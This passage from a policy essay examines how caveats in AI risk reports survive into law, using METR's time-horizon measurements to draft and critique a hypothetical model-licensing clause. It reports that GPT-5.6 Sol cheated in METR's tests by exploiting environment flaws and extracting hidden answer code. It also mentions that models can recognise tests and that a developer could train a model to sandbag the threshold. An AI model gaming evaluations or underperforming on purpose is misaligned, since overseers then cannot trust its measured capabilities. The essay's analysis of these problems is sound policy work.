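A simple message may also help. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a discussion of Tama's book, Erik Dahl asked whether commissions do better with a few proposals that would fit on a bumper sticker. He cited William Webster, who blamed one commission's lack of influence on having no single big recommendation to attract attention. Caveats make a message longer, but neither Dahl nor Tama tested whether they reduce adoption.

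### What the counts get wrong

Easy recommendations inflate an adoption rate. According to the Nuffield Foundation, around 40% of the select committees' recommendations asked for a small change or for existing policy to continue, and only about 20% concerned the government's flagship policies. A minister loses little by agreeing to continue what the department is already doing. Committees that know their adoption rate will be measured also have a reason to ask for less.

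Some commissions track how many of their own recommendations are carried out. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy against cyberattacks, and its main report of March 2020 made 82 recommendations. Its successor project, run by former members and staff, counted about 80% of them as carried out or nearly so in 2024, and about 70% a year later. The drop suggests that they were willing to report bad news, though they still decide what counts as "nearly" carried out. It also shows that a government can undo a recommendation after it has been counted as a success.

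The Solarium Commission was also less of an outsider than most groups that write risk reports, because four serving members of Congress sat on it and could promote its proposals in the annual defence bill. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in the same year, gave legislators draft statutory text with its final report in 2021. High adoption rates for bodies like these are a poor guide to how often Congress will adopt proposals from an outside nonprofit.

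Adoption is also a low standard of success. Dahl noted that Tama counts a commission as successful if it prompts a new law or policy, even one with no lasting or beneficial effect. The government adopted nearly all of ACGIH's list, although the association had asked governments not to. By Tama's measure, that would give ACGIH one of the best records of any outside body. A count of adopted recommendations would include neither the association's request nor the caveats that OSHA left out.

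Counts can also understate influence, especially if researchers stop looking early. The Hart-Rudman Commission warned in January 2001 that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The new administration largely ignored the warning, so a researcher who checked that August would have recorded a failure. After the attacks in September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on its main proposal. The Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002, with about 180,000 employees (Tama 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*).

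The lack of a licensing law by December 2026 may therefore be an early result for Gladstone. But if Congress passes one after a future accident, investigators will have to show that the drafters used Gladstone's plan. Lieberman used the Hart-Rudman proposal publicly, which left evidence of such use.

Other influence leaves no recommendation or rule to count. A department that expects a committee to criticise a policy may change it first, and the committee then has no reason to recommend the change. A report can also stop a bad idea from becoming policy, so no new rule results.

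### The limits of eight chosen cases

The eight cases cannot be used to check any of these base rates, because seven were chosen from proposals that had reached a binding text in some form. Cases chosen this way can show what happens to caveats on the way into law, but not how many reports never get that far. They may also make caveats look less harmful to a report's chances than they are. If officials tend to ignore heavily qualified reports, most of those reports will be missing from any sample of successes.

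The five AI cases are also not independent. RAND appears in the history of both the executive order and the EU's Code, Markus Anderljung helped write both the Code and the paper behind the compute threshold, and California legislators borrowed from earlier laws. Because the five cases span a short period and involve a small group of experts, they provide less evidence than five unrelated cases would. All eight cases come from the United States or the EU.

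The marks also involve judgment. Another reader might list different caveats, or call a change "weakened" where the table has "dropped". Eight cases are also too few to separate explanations that predict the same outcome. Annual audits in California, for example, were expensive and required standards that did not yet exist, so they may have been removed because of their cost, because a clear duty was hard to write, or both.

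A better test would start from the reports. Researchers could take every outside report on a subject from a given year, list the caveats before looking at any law, and follow the reports for a decade, including those that officials ignored. Two people could separately judge whether each caveat survived, then compare their answers. For frontier AI, the reports of 2023 would be a natural starting point, but the full results would not be available until 2033.

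## A worked example: turning an AI capability finding into a rule

More than 100 experts helped to produce the International AI Safety Report 2026, which summarises the research and leaves the choice of policy to others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wanted to help governments with what they call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, thinks AI is advancing faster than ways to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

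In September 2026 Bengio joined 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, on a paper that does make recommendations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. They urged governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of slowing it, and to prepare society for the results. Most of the specific proposals, such as compulsory reporting to governments and auditors, are things policymakers "should consider". The authors left policymakers to decide which companies the strongest duties should cover.

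| Subject of the caveat | International AI Safety Report | September paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future progress | By 2030 it could stall, continue or speed up sharply | Evidence for an explosion is preliminary and mixed, and shortages of compute or data could prevent one |
| Measurement | Models can recognise tests and exploit loopholes, so testers may miss dangers | Nobody has a precise test for when an explosion has begun |
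| Scope | Only risks that emerge at the frontier | Mainly acceleration through better software, not better chips |
| Use | Endorses no policy | A government could abuse new powers to slow every company except a favoured one |

The September paper's most quotable figure depends heavily on these caveats. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They use a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. With average published estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so nine doublings take

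4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The estimates of r come from three fields of AI research, and in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, limits progress.

Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems might complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In a note, they explain that they extrapolated this forecast from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They don't mention there that the measure is based on a 50% success rate or that METR distrusts its longest measurements, though they do warn in the main text that success on benchmarks may not carry over to real work. A legislator looking for a number to trigger new duties could easily choose the same measure.

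### What a time horizon measures

METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work alone.

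The horizon at any other success rate p follows from a formula that METR (2026) published in March:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls with task length. If h is 16 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the 80% horizon is 16 × 1/4 = 4 hours and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure the 99% horizon accurately.

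In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, METR thought the tasks could still show that one model was much more capable than another, but not precisely by how much. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain, because in January METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

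### A clause without the caveats

Suppose a legislator takes the 16-hour figure from METR's chart and writes the following clause. Both the clause and its later redraft are invented for this example.

> Illustration A. A developer may not release an AI model that can complete 16-hour tasks until an independent assessor has reviewed its safety.

The clause does not give a success rate. It covers Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate but not at 80%, because METR's chart puts the model at about 4 hours at the higher rate, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

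It also leaves out the kind of task. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A developer could use those figures to argue that its model was nowhere near 16 hours. Naam estimates that at 80% success, AI handles real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The comparison with METR's chart is imperfect, because METR's human times come from people new to the task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. But that would not fully explain the gaps he finds, which are more than thirtyfold.

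GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sometimes cheated during METR's tests by exploiting flaws in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. If METR discarded those attempts, the estimate would be 71 hours, and if it counted them as successes, more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

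Uncertainty about the estimates also affects the result. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The table shows which models the clause would cover if it used METR's best estimate, the lower end of the interval or the upper end.

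| Model and scoring | Best estimate (hours) | Interval (hours) | Covered by best estimate? | By lower end? | By upper end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 to 66 | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating fails | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | No | Yes |
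| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating succeeds | Over 270 | Not given | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Illustration A also applies only to models that a developer releases. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic that autumn covered several unreleased models. The clause also does not specify who measures the models. If only METR's published results counted, a developer could release a model that METR had not measured. METR says its list is incomplete, and after the May 2026 update the list still lacked figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

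### The clause redrafted

The second illustration turns these caveats into instructions. It gives the measuring to an invented public agency, the Evaluation Office.

> Illustration B.
>
> 1. A developer must notify the Evaluation Office when it finishes training a frontier model. It may not release a covered model, or put it into general use inside the company, until an independent assessor has reviewed its safety.
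> 2. A model is covered if its 50% time horizon on the Office's software tasks is 16 hours or more. The Office must measure the horizon within 30 days of the notice. The developer must provide the access this requires and may not edit the findings.
> 3. The Office counts an attempt that breaks a task's rules as a failure. It must also calculate the horizon with such attempts counted as successes.
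> 4. The Office presumes that a model is covered if the 95% interval from either calculation reaches 16 hours, or if it cannot calculate an interval.
> 5. The developer may rebut this presumption with reliable evidence that the model's software skills are below the 16-hour level. The duties apply until the Office decides.
> 6. By 1 March each year, the Office must review the tasks, the scoring rule and the 16-hour figure, and publish its conclusions.
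> 7. The Office may replace the time horizon with another measure after public notice and comment.

The clause would presume that all three models in the table are covered. Coverage does not show that a model is dangerous, because the ability to complete long software tasks is at most a rough sign of danger. The clause therefore requires only a safety review, not a ban.

### What each addition costs

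Naming who must do the measurement makes the clause clearer but the process slower. METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation, and several developers might finish models in the same month. The clause has no provision for the Office missing its 30-day deadline, so legislators would have to choose between delaying the developer and allowing a release without measurement.

Naming METR in the law would be simpler, since it already has the tasks. But the law would then either freeze one version of METR's test, much as OSHA froze ACGIH's exposure limits, or let a private group change legal duties whenever it updated its chart. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its recent published values by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take a model from 18 hours to 14.4, below the threshold, without any change in the model.

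METR also depends on the companies for access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern. Illustration B would stop a developer from editing the findings, so the Office would have to decide what to withhold, and companies would probably challenge some of those decisions in court.

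A developer can mislead even a measurer who has full access. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies have competed for high time horizons. But once a score of 16 hours brought new duties, a developer near the threshold would want a low score. It could train a model to do badly on tasks that look like the Office's, or provide software tools that bring out less of the model's ability.

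The scoring rule requires judgment, because people have to decide whether an attempt was cheating or an unexpected but legitimate solution. Counting all cheating as failure also creates a loophole, since a model that cheats more gets a lower horizon and may escape the duties. Illustration B therefore requires both calculations. At present, the scoring rule matters less than the rule on intervals. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval reaches 16 hours even when cheating counts as failure, so the presumption applies to the model either way. The scoring rule would matter more if better tests narrowed the intervals.

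The rule on wide intervals causes the most unnecessary coverage. It puts the burden of poor measurement on the developer, as the tenfold safety factor for children did when pesticide data were missing, which gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. A large company can afford these. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks, at 16 hours per attempt, would take 1,440 hours of work. But a small developer might face months of duties because nobody had yet built good enough tests. If legislators used the lower end of the interval instead, none of the results with a published interval would trigger the duties, and a developer would benefit from keeping the measurements poor.

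Leaving out such a rule also causes trouble, as with one of Anthropic's own thresholds. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR later estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had probably been crossed. Anthropic's statement came earlier, so they could both be right. But METR's interval includes values below and above 2, so it cannot settle whether the threshold has been crossed unless someone has decided in advance how to treat such a result.

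The right to rebut spares some harmless models, but it causes delay and favours companies with good lawyers. Those lawyers could cite, for example, Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of people. The word "reliable" would also cause disputes, as it has in pesticide law. METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol shows what useful evidence might look like. METR distrusted all three horizons, but concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. That conclusion would not have rebutted the presumption, because Mythos Preview was already among the best existing models.

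An annual review could still be too slow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update in November, six months after the warning about long tasks. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse where the work required judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. More frequent reviews would keep up better, but they would give developers less time to plan and lobbyists more chances to weaken the number.

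Reviewers would also struggle to choose a new threshold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The Office therefore could not assume that doubling the threshold from 16 to 32 hours would represent the same gain in ability as doubling it from 8 to 16. Fitting the curve differently could also move a model across the threshold.

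The power to replace the measure keeps the clause usable if time horizons stop being informative, but it makes the law less predictable. A developer that starts training a model this year would not know what test it would face next year. An official could also choose a new measure that happens to catch one unpopular company, the kind of abuse that Chan and colleagues warned about. Notice and comment would make this harder to hide but might take many months, during which the old measure would still apply.

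If legislators would accept only two of these additions, the two should be naming who does the measuring and the rule on intervals, because without them nobody can tell which models the clause covers today. The power to replace the measure would probably matter more after a few years.

### Writing for adoption

Researchers may object that drafting rules would corrupt their work. An author who wants a law has reason to prefer one clean number, or to choose the scoring method that puts a worrying model over the threshold. Writing for attention can have a similar effect. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised METR's first technical report on time horizons for describing its limits carefully, but complained that METR's blog and tweets left those limits out. METR avoided this in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it gave all three estimates and endorsed none.

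The best reply to the objection is that caveats protect nobody if nobody can apply them. That post also illustrates this reply, because it contains three numbers and a warning against relying on any of them. A legislator who still wants a threshold after reading it will choose a number herself, perhaps on a lobbyist's advice, and she knows less than METR about what the choice implies. Similarly, OSHA made ACGIH's exposure values binding despite the association's warnings.

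The objection is right about findings, such as an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which researchers should not change in the hope of influencing a law. The reply is right about rules, because whether a model with that interval should face duties is a choice about who bears the consequences of a mistake, and that choice belongs to legislators. Researchers can still show them what each option would do, as in the table of models here.

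Researchers can reduce the temptation to slant their findings by publishing them first and offering alternative draft clauses in a separate document. Readers could then check whether a number or an interval changed between the two. Researchers could still choose tasks or scoring methods with a law in mind, so they should also publish the scoring rule before they test the model.
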